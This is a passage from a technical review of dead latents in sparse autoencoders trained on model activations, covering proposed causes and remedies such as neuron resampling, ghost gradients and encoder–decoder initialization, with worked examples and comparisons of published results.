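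Whitening rotates the data onto its principal components and rescales each one to the same variance. Simon and colleagues used it to get 0% dead latents at initialization on every model they tested. But whitening also changes what the SAE learns, because an error in a direction that hardly varies now counts as much as one in a direction that varies a lot.

A year earlier, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, had linked dead latents to a milder form of the same problem. They measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions that the data uses substantially. It was about 60% of the available dimensions for attention outputs, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. SAEs trained on attention outputs also had far more dead latents. In SAEs with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 32, trained at layer 23 of Llama 3.1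 8B, 70% of latents were dead for the attention output and 0.3% for the residual stream.

To test the link, they initialized all latents in the subspace of the 768 directions (out of 4,096) along which the data varied most. At layer 15, with an L0 of 50, the number of dead latents fell from about 16,000 to 4. Using a random subspace of the same size made results worse. With a million latents, the new initialization alone left many dead. The paper's headline drop in dead latents, from 87% to under 1%, also required a different optimizer, SparseAdam, which doesn't update a latent's weights or running averages when its gradient is zero.

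Rare latents probably stop firing because Adam makes large updates when they fire after a long inactive period. While a latent's gradient is exactly zero, both of Adam's averages decay toward zero. At the usual settings, the next gradient then moves the weight by about three times the learning rate in one step, and by about 32 times in total over the next few dozen steps, so one unlucky firing can make the latent inactive again. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the problem to stale momentum that builds up while a latent is inactive, but Adam's momentum decays when the gradient is zero.

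Wang and colleagues write that it is unresolved whether low rank causes latents to die. The mean offset may explain part of their result, since their SAEs started with both biases at zero and their experiments varied the subspace but not the centring. Restricting latents to high-variance directions can also weaken the offset relative to the signal. A random subspace would shrink the offset and the signal about equally, which fits the poor results with random subspaces. Training centred SAEs on the same attention outputs would help to separate the effect of low rank from that of the offset.

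The two papers' rank percentages aren't directly comparable because Wang and colleagues compute effective rank from singular values, while Simon and colleagues compute it from variances. Variances are proportional to the squares of singular values, so using them gives a lower effective rank for the same data.

### Feature starvation

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, return to the L1 penalty but give it a different role. For a fixed set of decoder vectors, each input has a best sparse code, the list of activations that minimizes the reconstruction error plus the penalty. An SAE's encoder has to predict this code in one step. They argue that this becomes too hard when many decoder vectors are similar, because small changes in the input can then cause large changes in the best code.

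If two latents have identical decoder vectors and a feature has strength 2, the activations (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all give the same reconstruction and the same L1 penalty, so nothing determines which latent should fire. A small difference between the latents can lead one to represent the whole feature and the other to stop firing. One remedy includes a penalty on squared activations, which favours sharing because the penalty is 2 for (1, 1) and 4 for (2, 0). It also gives each latent its own L1 weight, which is lower for latents that are often active.

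On Pythia-70M at an L0 near 32, the new method had 1.3% dead latents and TopK had 13.9%, but at an L0 near 16, TopK did better, with 2.3% against 6.6%. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 latents, the new method reduced the dead share from 80–88% to 39–55%, but its reconstructions were much worse, with explained variance falling from 0.51 to 0.20 at an L0 near 32. The paper suggests that many of the remaining dead latents may have needed more data than the run's 400 million tokens.

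These comparisons are weak evidence for the proposed cause. The theory concerns the L1 penalty, but the main baseline is TopK, which doesn't use it. None of the SAEs had an extra loss to keep latents alive, although TopK SAEs usually have one.

The synthetic test's result could also come from a mean offset in the data. The test's decoder vectors are similar because all 1,024 of them have one shared direction mixed in. If the features have positive strengths, as a ReLU SAE assumes, nearly every input contains a large amount of that direction, which produces the offset. In the most extreme setting, TopK SAEs had 97.7% dead latents at k = 16 and 96.5% at k = 32. For an SAE with 1,024 latents, Simon and colleagues' formula approaches 98.4% and 96.9% as γ grows. The match doesn't prove that the offset caused the dead latents, but centring the data would be an easy check.

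### What remains unexplained in language models

Most of these explanations can be true together, because the mean offset and low rank act before training, while the penalty and the optimizer act during it. In the Stable Diffusion experiment described above, the SAE was centred and started with no dead latents, but a strong L1 penalty still killed most of its latents. Simon and colleagues say that a high learning rate can also kill latents, whether or not the data is centred, but the plot they cite shows that fewer than 6% of latents died in centred SAEs at every learning rate tested.

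For ordinary language models, the offset is probably not the main difficulty. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead latents on every language model in their main comparison, but those SAEs were small, with 8,192 latents. Wang and colleagues studied larger SAEs on the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. At an L0 of 32, the share of dead latents rose from 27% with 16,384 latents to 61% with 65,536. At an L0 of 128, it never exceeded 0.5%.

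With 32,768 latents and an L0 of 32, 46% of latents were dead at layer 15 and 0.3% at layer 23. Low rank doesn't explain this, because the residual streams at the two layers have almost the same effective rank. Nor does an L1 penalty, because TopK doesn't use one. That leaves competition among many latents for a few active slots. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists such competition as a cause of dead latents, along with poor initialization and too strong a penalty. But competition alone doesn't explain why so many more latents died at layer 15, and a difference in γ between the layers could still contribute.

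Training may also settle into a solution that wastes latents and that small steps can't improve. Tang and Saini (2025) give a mathematical account of dead latents along these lines in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The experiments in *SynthSAEBench* also suggest this. At an L0 of 15, more latents counted as dead even with an extra loss to revive them, especially in Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested sets of latents at once. These latents still fired occasionally, much like the ultralow-density latents of 2023, although the SAEs in *SynthSAEBench* select latents by rank instead of using an L1 penalty.

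## Resampling dead latents during training

Anthropic's 2023 remedy for dead latents was to pause training at intervals, find the latents that had gone silent, and give them new weights copied from inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly. Bricken and colleagues call this neuron resampling, and their appendix gives it as six steps:

1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the latents that have not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
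2. Compute the SAE's loss on a random set of 819,200 inputs.
3. Give each of these inputs a chance of selection proportional to the square of its loss.
4. For each dead latent, draw one input using those chances, rescale it to length 1, and make it the latent's decoder vector.
5. Point the encoder vector the same way, with 0.2 times the average length of the live latents' encoder vectors, and set the encoder bias to zero.
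6. Reset Adam's running averages for every weight that has just changed.

### What each step prevents

With 8,192 vectors in a batch, 12,500 steps cover about 102 million inputs. A latent that fires once in 10 million inputs will fire about ten times in that window, so rare but useful latents are not resampled. Neither are most of the ultralow-density latents, which fire at about the same rate. All four checks fall in the first tenth of a million-step run, so latents that die later are not resampled either.

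Squaring the loss concentrates the new latents on the inputs with the highest loss. An input with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to be drawn. Drawing at random also keeps the new latents different from each other, because always taking the single worst input would give every dead latent the same weights. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes the worst input in the current batch, but each of its latents connects to only some of the coordinates, so the copies differ.

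One side effect is that resampling selects large activations much more often. If one vector is twice as long as another and the SAE misses the same fraction of both, the longer vector's squared error is 4 times as large and its chance of selection is 16 times as large. If a few tokens at a site have extremely large activations, they could seed most of the new latents.

A small example shows why steps 4 and 5 set the weights as they do. Suppose an input has length 2 and the SAE misses a part of length 1, at right angles to the reconstruction, so the squared error is 1. Suppose also that live encoder vectors have an average length of 1, and ignore the pre-encoder bias.

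- **Decoder vector.** As shown earlier, training favours a higher activation only if 2dᵢ·(x − x̂) is greater than λ. For the copied input the left side is 1, compared with about ±0.09 for a typical random vector in 512 dimensions.
- **Encoder length.** At full length, the new latent would fire at strength 2 and add the whole input on top of the existing reconstruction, raising the squared error from 1 to 3. At 0.2 of that length it fires at 0.4, and the error falls to 0.76. The best possible value with this decoder vector is 0.75.
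- **Encoder bias.** If the latent kept an old bias of −0.5, that would cancel the 0.4, and the latent would be silent even on the input it was copied from.

Bricken and colleagues describe the short encoder vector and the zero bias as crucial because they make the new latent fire only weakly, which disturbs the rest of the SAE less. The drawback of the zero bias is that the latent fires on any input that has a positive dot product with its encoder vector, which could be around half of all inputs. This raises L0 until training lowers the bias or turns the vector.

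The last step is to reset the optimizer. AI Safety Foundation's *Adam Optimizer with a reset method*, a documentation page for an open-source SAE library, explains that Adam's running averages are wrong after the weights are edited by hand. These outdated averages should matter little for latents that are truly dead, because 12,500 steps of zero gradients have already shrunk √v to about 0.2% of its old value. They matter more when the resampled latents still fire occasionally.

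Resetting the averages to zero also leaves the next updates too large, including those to rare latents. If the gradient stays constant, updates to a newly reset weight peak at about 6.6 times the learning rate after a dozen steps and are still about 26% too large after 1,000. Adam corrects for averages that start at zero, but the correction usually depends on the number of steps since training began, so by step 25,000 it has no effect.

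### Nanda's random weights

Bricken and colleagues report that their procedure also worked better than giving dead latents new random weights, the method Nanda used in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*. Every 120 million tokens, he re-initialized all latents that fired on fewer than 1 in 100,000 tokens. He named this step as a possible reason why about 60% of his latents were ultralow-density, compared with 7% in Anthropic's main SAE.

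Part of the gap comes from how the two groups counted. Nanda classed a latent as ultralow-density if it fired on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tokens, while Anthropic's cut-off was 1 in a million. By the end of training, most of the latents in his cluster fired on between 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 10,000 tokens, so Anthropic wouldn't have counted them. Nanda's cut-off would also have included many of Anthropic's ordinary latents, which typically fired on between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million tokens. His cluster was still a problem, because it was clearly separate from his other latents and he couldn't interpret it, but the two percentages don't measure how much worse his SAE was.

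About 1.6 billion tokens into the 2-billion-token run, the rare latents began to fire more often and rose above the threshold for replacement. The final cluster therefore includes latents that his code had stopped resetting.

Shehper's reproduction, whose code picks inputs for resampling by their loss, ended with percentages close to Anthropic's, which fits Nanda's suspicion. But random re-initialization doesn't always produce a large cluster of ultralow-density latents. A follow-up in the comments on Nanda's post describes SAEs trained with the same settings on the MLP outputs of a two-layer model, which had some dead latents but few ultralow-density ones.

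### Conmy's ablations

Conmy tested the choice more directly, on the same one-layer model that Nanda had used. In *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, he ranks five parts of the recipe by their effect on L0 and loss recovered:

| Rank | Choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Width of the SAE | Anthropic's published plot, where wider SAEs recover more of the loss |
| 2 | Resampling | Large jumps in loss recovered at the resampling steps, with a brief surge in L0 that settles slightly above its old level |
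| 3 | Learning-rate warm-up at the start and after each resample | Higher loss recovered in SAEs with about 65,000 and 131,000 latents |
| 4 | Learning rate | Lower rates killed latents more slowly, but seemed to end at a higher L0 without recovering more of the loss |
| 5 | Shuffling | Three unshuffled runs seemed better than the best shuffled ones |

Conmy also replaced Anthropic's resampling with ordinary re-initialization in several SAEs with 131,000 latents. L0 fell slightly, but loss recovered fell a lot, and by more than it did without warm-up. This is the best outside evidence from 2023 that the details of resampling matter, because the language model and the width stayed the same. The lower L0 suggests that many of the re-initialized latents soon died again, though Conmy doesn't report how many were alive.

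Conmy added a learning-rate warm-up after resampling to Anthropic's recipe, and Sam Marks added one to another open-source implementation at around the same time. Immediately after each resample, Conmy cut the learning rate to a tenth of its normal value, then raised it back along a cosine curve over 1,000 steps. He doesn't explain why this helps. One likely reason is that it dampens the burst of oversized updates that follows the Adam reset, which lasts about as long as his warm-up. In the constant-gradient case above, starting at a tenth of the learning rate reduces the peak update from 6.6 times the normal rate to about 0.7 times.

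The ranking is provisional, as the title of his post suggests. He wrote it up a month after the experiments and hadn't tried hard to find flaws in them. His scores don't show whether the latents were interpretable. He also stopped many runs early, most of them at about 60,000 steps, after only the first two of his four resampling points (steps 20,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000).

Conmy checked whether short training could explain his findings and thought it couldn't. The scores had mostly levelled off, and the runs with warm-up did better even though they had trained for less time than the runs without it. He was less sure about the learning rate, because all the runs he could find had ended very early.

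### Why shuffling seemed not to matter

Conmy normally shuffled a buffer of about 524,000 tokens before drawing batches from it. The three runs without shuffling scored well even though they had seen less data than the shuffled runs. An early test on another model gave ambiguous results.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Conmy, later got the opposite result while developing gated SAEs. They found it important to shuffle their buffer of a million activations when working with Pythia-2.8B, a larger model. They note that their text passages were 2,048 tokens long, while Conmy's had been 128.

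That difference could account for much of the conflict. Both used batches of 4,096 tokens. Without shuffling, a batch would hold tokens from about 32 of Conmy's short passages but only 2 of the long ones. Conmy's data loader also randomized the document order before he collected activations, so his "unshuffled" batches were already fairly mixed. His result probably applies only to short passages and doesn't justify skipping shuffling in general.

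### The costs of resampling

Resampling changes many weights at once, and Bricken and colleagues warn that their version still caused sudden spikes in the loss. Resampling too often made training diverge (the loss grew instead of settling), but they don't say at what frequency this happened.

New latents also need time to train. The post *some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning*, from December 2023, describes SAEs with an unexpectedly high L0, caused by a group of latents that fired very often. The training code had resampled every 30,000 steps, the last time at step 90,000 of 100,000. The post suggests, "with very low confidence", that the last batch of new latents hadn't had time to become sparse. This is plausible because new latents start with a bias of zero, which lets them fire on a large share of inputs. Anthropic's schedule, by comparison, left 900,000 steps after the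 last resample.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues followed Anthropic's resampling procedure with Conmy's warm-up. They found resampling inconvenient mainly because each resample raised both L0 and loss recovered, which made it harder to compare settings during tuning. Resampling generally stopped helping after just over a billion tokens. Anthropic last resampled at a similar point, after about 820 million tokens.

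Even with resampling, the number of latents that would die was unpredictable. In two standard SAEs trained at the same learning rate on layer 20 of Gemma-7B's residual stream, 99.9% of latents were alive with λ at 0.00004, but only 36% with λ at 0.00003. The weaker penalty left far more latents dead, the opposite of what we would expect if the L1 penalty caused latents to die.

Resampling also worked less well as SAEs grew. In January 2024, Anthropic reported that very large SAEs could easily have more than 50% dead latents even with resampling, and proposed ghost gradients as a better method. In its April update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic reported that it had stopped using both methods because its new recipe left less than 1% of latents dead without them.

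### Resampling after 2024

Other groups kept using resampling. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) combined Anthropic's procedure with Conmy's learning-rate schedule and found that resampling generally improved the recovery score on small language models. This agrees with the earlier results, though those came from models of a similar size.

Tang, Saini and colleagues compared training with and without resampling on a much larger model, using an SAE with 131,072 latents at layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B. The run with resampling reached a lower final loss. However, the comparison is a single pair of training curves, and the whole run used only about 123 million activations. Bricken and colleagues waited for almost that many inputs before counting a latent as dead, so some of the latents that Tang and colleagues replaced may have been rarely active rather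 than dead.

Tang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why resampling should help. Their simplest example has two features and two latents. One latent responds to both features and reconstructs each as an average of the two, while the other latent is dead. The reconstruction is poor, but every gradient is zero, so ordinary training can't improve it. They argue that resampling gets the SAE out of this state by pointing the dead latent at what the SAE reconstructs badly.

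Anthropic's exact procedure would fail in this example because the example uses TopK with k = 1. If the dead latent were reset to the first feature's direction, its short encoder vector would give it a value of about 0.28 on that feature. TopK would keep only the live latent, which has a value of 1, so the reset latent would still get no gradient. With a ReLU alone, both latents would fire and training could strengthen the reset one. Starting with a short encoder vector therefore suits ReLU SAEs better than TopK SAEs.

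Some TopK recipes still start new latents weakly. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) gives them an encoder vector of length 0.1 and a bias of zero. It picks inputs at random, regardless of their loss, and copies the normalized reconstruction error instead of the input. Copying the error aims the decoder vector more precisely. In the earlier example with an input of length 2, it would raise 2dᵢ·(x − x̂) from 1 to 2, the maximum for a decoder vector of length 1.

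Recent tests provide little evidence of how much resampling helps newer designs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) used resampling in improved training recipes for JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. SAEs trained with these recipes recovered known features much better than those trained with the original recipes. But the improved recipes also lowered the learning rate towards the end of training and retuned the sparsity setting, so the gain can't be attributed to resampling alone.

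## Why ghost gradients were adopted and then dropped

In January 2024, Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton of Anthropic proposed ghost gradients, or "ghost grads", as a replacement for resampling. Resampling acts at a few fixed points in training, while ghost gradients update dead latents at every step through an extra loss term. Other researchers adopted the method within weeks, and Anthropic withdrew its recommendation in March. Ghost gradients seemed to revive latents, but it was much harder to tell how much they improved an SAE, because researchers kept changing other parts of the training recipe at the same time.

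### The algorithm

Ghost gradients get a training signal to dead latents by replacing the ReLU, which is flat below zero, with a function that isn't. On each batch, the training code does the following:

1. Compute the reconstruction x̂ as usual, and the residual r = x − x̂, which is the part of the input that the SAE missed.
2. Run the SAE again with only the dead latents (those that haven't fired for 2 million tokens), using an exponential instead of the ReLU. If zᵢ is the pre-activation of latent i, this pass gives the ghost output u = Σ exp(zᵢ)dᵢ.
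3. Scale u to half the length of r, by multiplying it by s = ‖r‖ / (2‖u‖).
4. Compute the squared error between the two, ‖r − su‖².
5. Multiply this error by the factor m that makes it as large as the ordinary reconstruction loss.
6. Add the result to the training loss.

The code must treat s and m as constants when it computes gradients. Raising every dead pre-activation by the same amount only makes u longer, and if s adjusted, it would cancel that change exactly. If m adjusted too, the ghost loss would always equal the ordinary loss, whatever the dead latents did. Jermyn and Templeton don't say whether to hold the residual constant as well. If it isn't held constant, the ghost loss also trains the live latents and pushes them to leave errors that match the ghost output.

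Suppose the residual is (1, 0) and the only dead latent has a pre-activation of −3 and a decoder vector of (0.8, 0.6). The exponential of −3 is about 0.05, so the ghost output is (0.04, 0.03). Step 3 multiplies this by 10 to get (0.4, 0.3), which leaves an error of (0.6, −0.3). A training step raises the pre-activation zᵢ if dᵢ·(r − su) is positive, and here it is 0.3. The same step turns the decoder vector towards (0.6, −0.3), and so towards the residual. If the decoder vector had been (0, 1), the dot product would have been −0.5 and the step would have lowered the pre-activation.

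Jermyn and Templeton chose the exponential because it is always positive and rising, so a dead latent can become more active only if its pre-activation becomes less negative. They scaled the output to less than the residual's length so that the loss would tend to increase activity. By the formula above, raising all the dead pre-activations together reduces the loss only if the ghost output points within 60° of the residual. If the output were scaled to the residual's full length, raising them together would never reduce the loss. A random decoder vector is usually almost at right angles to the residual, so the loss has to turn it toward the residual first, and it raises a latent's pre-activation mainly on inputs where the latent could already be useful.

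Ghost gradients can be implemented incorrectly in many ways. An unsigned explainer, *A note on ghost grads*, reports that a couple of independent implementations added the pre-encoder bias to the ghost output. The reconstruction already includes that bias, so the residual doesn't contain it, and the dead latents in those implementations were learning to cancel it.

### The case for it in January

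Jermyn and Templeton reported that ghost gradients left very few dead latents, and often none. They also found that the resulting SAEs matched or outperformed SAEs trained with resampling that had the same number of live latents. Matching that number was a sensible control, since an SAE with more live latents should score better anyway. But they published no figures for either result, and asked readers to treat their notes like preliminary results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

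They estimated that the second pass roughly doubled the compute needed to train the SAE. They argued that this was worthwhile in very large SAEs, where resampling left so many latents dead. If training compute is proportional to width, a resampled SAE with 100,000 latents, half of them dead, takes as much compute to train as an SAE with 50,000 latents and ghost gradients, and both have 50,000 live latents. Ghost gradients therefore save compute only when resampling leaves more than 50% of latents dead.

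The cut-off of 2 million tokens was also much shorter than the roughly 102 million inputs that Bricken and colleagues waited before resampling a latent. A latent that fires on average once in a million tokens will be silent for 2 million in a row about 14% of the time. The ghost loss therefore also acted on some latents that fired rarely but worked normally.

### A bug that helped

In February, Tom Conerly of Anthropic reported that a bug in the team's code had marked every latent as dead for an unspecified number of steps at the start of training, so the ghost loss had applied to all of them. When the team fixed the bug, the training loss got worse. The loss he reported was the reconstruction error plus the L1 term, without the ghost term, so the ghost loss itself didn't distort the comparison.

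The steps published in January therefore probably didn't match the code that produced the January results. A reader who followed them exactly would have built the fixed version, which performed worse.

Conerly also narrowed the original claim. Ghost gradients had been a big improvement on one-layer language models, but early experiments on larger models showed little difference. He wrote that the team didn't understand well when or why the method helped, and was unsure whether it would still help on large models once other settings had changed.

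### Good SAEs from broken code

Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, had meanwhile released 12 SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small. His earlier SAEs had about 50,000 latents and took about 20 hours to train on a billion tokens, with three rounds of resampling. The new ones had about 25,000 latents and took 3 hours to train on 300 million tokens, with similar reconstruction scores. Few latents were dead outside the early layers. Bloom attributed much of the improvement to ghost gradients.

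By the next day, someone had pointed out a mistake in his code. It applied the ReLU first and the exponential second, so it computed exp(ReLU(z)) instead of exp(z). The table compares this with the correct function and with a capped version that Google DeepMind later used:

| Pre-activation z | exp(z) | exp(ReLU(z)), Bloom's bug | exp(min(z, 0)), Google DeepMind's cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067, rising | 1, flat | 0.0067, rising |
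| −1 | 0.37, rising | 1, flat | 0.37, rising |
| 10 | 22,026, rising | 22,026, rising | 1, flat |

A dead latent has a negative pre-activation on every input, and the buggy function is flat for negative values. The ghost loss could still change the direction of the latent's decoder vector, but it sent no gradient to the encoder, so it couldn't make the latent fire, which is the problem the exponential was meant to solve.

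Bloom ran ablations and found that the released SAEs were still quite good, even though his implementation of ghost gradients was incorrect. The SAEs for later layers had few dead latents simply because he had halved the number of latents when he added ghost gradients. He got even fewer dead latents with a correct implementation, so ghost gradients did help, but the released SAEs weren't evidence of that.

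Besides changing the width, he had cut the training data by more than two thirds, which could also have reduced the number of dead latents, since Bricken and colleagues had seen more latents die in longer runs. He had started the pre-encoder bias at the geometric median and used a learning-rate warm-up that he thought kept latents alive early in training. To separate the effect of ghost gradients from that of width, he would have needed four runs, with and without the ghost loss at each width, and with all other settings the same.

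### Google DeepMind's replication

Senthooran Rajamanoharan ran the most careful outside test, published in Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* on 19 April 2024, after Anthropic's withdrawal. The test compares trade-off curves of loss recovered, or of the increase in the language model's loss, against L0. It covers models from one layer up to Pythia-2.8B, and MLP neurons, MLP outputs and the residual stream.

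Ghost gradients kept latents alive and worked better than having no remedy for dead latents, but they typically gave a worse trade-off curve than resampling. Having few dead latents was therefore not enough to show that an SAE was better, because revived latents can be active without contributing much.

Rajamanoharan worked out the gradient and noticed that it was larger for each dead latent when there were fewer of them. This happens because step 3 always scales the ghost output to half the length of the residual, so a single dead latent has to supply all of the output that thousands would otherwise share.

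Take an SAE with 100,000 latents, a residual of length 1, and the same pre-activation for every dead latent. A latent's gradient is proportional to its share of the scaled output. If all the dead latents' decoder vectors point the same way, that share is 0.5 divided by the number of dead latents, which is the inverse proportion that Rajamanoharan describes. If the decoder vectors are random, they partly cancel, and the share is 0.5 divided by the *square root* of that number. His fix was to multiply the ghost loss by the fraction of latents that are dead:

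| Relative gradient per dead latent | 1% dead (1,000) | 50% dead (50,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, original loss | 0.0005 | 0.00001 |
| Same direction, after the fix | 0.000005 | 0.000005 |
| Random directions, original loss | 0.016 | 0.0022 |
| Random directions, after the fix | 0.00016 | 0.0011 |

When the directions agree, each latent's gradient is 50 times as large when 1% of latents are dead as when 50% are, and the fix removes the difference exactly. When the directions are random, the original difference is only about sevenfold, and the fix overcorrects, leaving a difference of about sevenfold in the opposite direction. Real dead latents probably fall in between. Rajamanoharan thought there were likely more principled ways to get the scaling right.

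The rescaled loss did improve on the original, though, giving a better trade-off curve on every model and site he compared. It performed about as well as resampling, especially at L0 values between 20 and 100.

Google DeepMind's team trained with Adam, which largely cancels the scale of a gradient, so it isn't obvious why the scale should matter so much. A truly dead latent gets its gradient only from the ghost loss, so multiplying that loss by 0.01 should hardly change how fast the latent moves. The scale does matter for parameters that get gradients from both the ghost loss and the ordinary loss, such as the pre-encoder bias and the parameters of latents that the code wrongly counts as dead. It also matters just after a latent revives, because Adam's average of squared gradients still reflects the large ghost gradients, which would make the latent's ordinary updates too small for thousands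 of steps. The replication doesn't test these possibilities separately.

### Why the bug may have helped

The replication also suggests why Anthropic's bug helped. Rajamanoharan varied how long the code treated all latents as dead, from 0 to 100,000 steps. Longer was always better with the original loss, but it made little difference with the rescaled loss.

He conjectures that the bug helped by shrinking the gradient for each dead latent. If only 1,000 of 100,000 latents are dead but the code marks all of them as dead, the ghost output is spread over 100 times as many latents. The rescaled loss already makes this correction, so adding the bug doesn't improve it. This is good evidence for the conjecture, which explains both why the bug helped and why it stopped helping. But the experiment used SAEs trained on the MLP outputs of a one-layer model, and Anthropic never published a test of the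 idea on its own models.

A footnote in the write-up says that the method scales the ghost output to half the length of the *input activations*, but Jermyn and Templeton's algorithm at Anthropic uses half the length of the residual. The footnote is probably a slip. If the residual were 30% as long as the input, a ghost output half as long as the input would be longer than the residual, and the loss would generally push dead latents down, whereas Rajamanoharan found that the method kept them alive.

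### Divergence, cost and differences between sites

Training with ghost gradients occasionally diverged because some latents fired strongly after the code had marked them as dead. At a pre-activation of 10, the exponential is about 22,000, so such a latent makes up almost all of the ghost output. Above about 89, the exponential is too large for 32-bit floating point. Replacing the exponential with exp(min(z, 0)) stopped the divergence and left the gradient unchanged for latents that really were dead. Divergence had been more common when the code applied the ghost loss to all latents early in training, as Anthropic's bug did.

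Two other findings suggested that the method could be simpler and faster than Jermyn and Templeton's version. Leaving out step 5, which matches the ghost loss to the ordinary loss, had little effect. The ghost loss made each training step take about 50% longer, rather than twice as long, because it needed an extra pass through only the decoder. Ghost gradients would therefore be worth the extra time if resampling left more than a third of the latents dead.

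On the one-layer model, resampling did comparatively better on MLP neurons, and ghost gradients did better on MLP outputs. This surprised Rajamanoharan, because the outputs are the neuron activations multiplied by a fixed matrix, plus a constant. He suggested that he might not have tuned the settings well enough for each site. If so, the ranking of the two methods at a single site reflects the tuning as much as the methods. A group that tested only one site could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

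Ghost gradients could also fail when λ was very small, while resampling converged reliably. Rajamanoharan thought that an SAE with almost no sparsity penalty reconstructs best with about 1,000 latents that are always active, which conflicts with a loss designed to keep every latent alive. The failure wasn't a serious objection, because SAEs with such a small λ have too high an L0 to be useful. Overall, Google DeepMind saw no compelling reason to switch from resampling.

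### Anthropic's withdrawal

In March 2024, Anthropic reported that after several other changes to its training, including bug fixes, it could "no longer see meaningful improvements" from some of its earlier recommendations, among them ghost gradients. The team maintained that these had been real improvements to the process it used at the time. It didn't yet describe the other changes because it wanted to test them further, so readers had no replacement recommendations for a few weeks.

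The new recipe followed in April and left under 1% of latents dead without resampling or ghost gradients. Anthropic now counted a latent as dead if it hadn't fired in 10 million inputs. The recipe worked even with several million latents, which removed the January argument for the extra compute of a second pass.

The team's criteria for choosing settings also counted against ghost gradients. The team looked for changes that consistently reduced the training loss by at least 1%, or that kept the loss about equal and made the setup simpler. Adding either resampling or ghost gradients to the new recipe made training more complicated without reducing the loss, so neither met the criteria.

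### What the changes can and can't be credited with

Anthropic's test shows that ghost gradients were redundant in the April recipe, but not that they had never worked, or which of the new choices made them unnecessary. The recipe changed the starting weights, the treatment of decoder vectors, the scale of the data and the schedules for λ and the learning rate, among other things, and the team said it hadn't ablated every decision. The March report also mentions bug fixes without describing them, so an outsider who removed the published changes one at a time might still not find the one that made ghost gradients unnecessary.

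Testing one change at a time can also mislead a team when two remedies fix the same problem. Suppose two remedies each reduce the share of dead latents from 50% to 1% on their own. The one the team tries first will seem to solve the problem, and adding the other will seem useless. If the finished recipe includes both, removing either one makes nothing worse, so each looks unnecessary. The team would have to remove both to see that it needs at least one.

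Google DeepMind found a mild interaction of this kind when it tried some of Anthropic's other suggestions. Removing the pre-encoder bias made SAEs slightly worse when Adam's averaging of past gradients was at its default setting, but made almost no difference when averaging was turned off. A team that tested only one of these settings could not have seen that the effect of removing the bias depended on averaging.

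The groups also used different measures. Jermyn and Templeton emphasized the number of dead latents, Conerly looked at the training loss, and Rajamanoharan compared loss recovered at each L0. Their results can all be true, because ghost gradients could revive nearly every latent, lower the loss on a one-layer model, and still give a worse trade-off curve than resampling.

By May 2024, the survey *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* had described ghost gradients as suboptimal, citing both Google DeepMind and Anthropic. That is fair for the original version compared with resampling, but the survey leaves out that a one-line change had made ghost gradients perform as well as resampling, and that Anthropic had dropped resampling too.

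### What happened to the method afterwards

Gao and colleagues kept the main idea of ghost gradients in their AuxK loss, which adds only about 10% to training compute. Version 6 of SAELens, an open-source training library that grew out of Bloom's code, removed ghost gradients in 2025, along with other options labeled legacy.

More recently, Simon and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with ghost gradients, with centring, and with neither, at values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1. On some models, ghost gradients partly prevented latents from dying during training. They didn't fix latents that were already dead before training because of a mean offset, but centring did at low λ. This kind of comparison, which was missing in 2024, separates two causes of dead latents that a single count combines.

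Simon and colleagues suspect the exponential is the cause. An offset can make pre-activations extremely negative, and the exponential of such a number is tiny, so the gradient would be tiny too. In Anthropic's version this can't be the whole explanation, because step 3 scales the ghost output back up. If every dead latent had a pre-activation of −20, the scaling would cancel the small exponentials completely. A latent's gradient therefore depends on how far its pre-activation lies below those of the other dead latents. If their decoder vectors fit the residual equally well, a latent at −20 gets a gradient roughly 3 million times smaller than one at −5.

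However, scaling can't help if the offset is large enough. In 32-bit arithmetic, the exponential of any number below about −104 rounds to zero. AlphaFold3's mean vector has a length of about 80,000 in 384 dimensions, so a random encoder vector of length 1 would typically have a shift of about 4,000. Nearly all the latents with negative shifts would have a ghost activation of exactly zero and get no gradient, as with a ReLU.

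Researchers still use the name "ghost gradients" although the original algorithm has been dropped, and they use it loosely. The default "Ghost Grad" in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) is an extra loss with a weight of 1/32, the weight that Gao and colleagues typically use for AuxK. *Specialization after Generalization* (2025) credits ghost gradients to Gao and colleagues and gives its version a weight of a million. In October 2026, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) still listed ghost gradients among the remedies that have proved effective. It cited as evidence an OpenAI SAE with only 7% dead latents, although OpenAI's team had developed AuxK to reduce dead latents. When a paper from after 2024 reports using ghost gradients, readers have to check the formula to find out which loss it means.

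## Initialization and auxiliary losses that keep latents alive

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described two remedies for dead latents that many later recipes use. They start each latent's encoder vector in the same direction as its decoder vector, and they add AuxK, an extra loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed. In January 2025, Anthropic published a recipe with two different remedies, setting each latent's starting bias from the data and adding a small penalty when a latent is off. The evidence for OpenAI's remedies is much stronger.

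### Matching the encoder to the decoder

If the encoder and decoder start with independent random weights, a new latent fires on one kind of input but adds an unrelated direction to the output, so it is as likely to make the reconstruction worse as better. Gao's team instead chooses random decoder vectors of length 1 and points each latent's encoder vector in the same direction as its decoder vector. The encoder matrix therefore starts as a scaled transpose of the decoder matrix, and each latent fires on inputs that contain its decoder direction.

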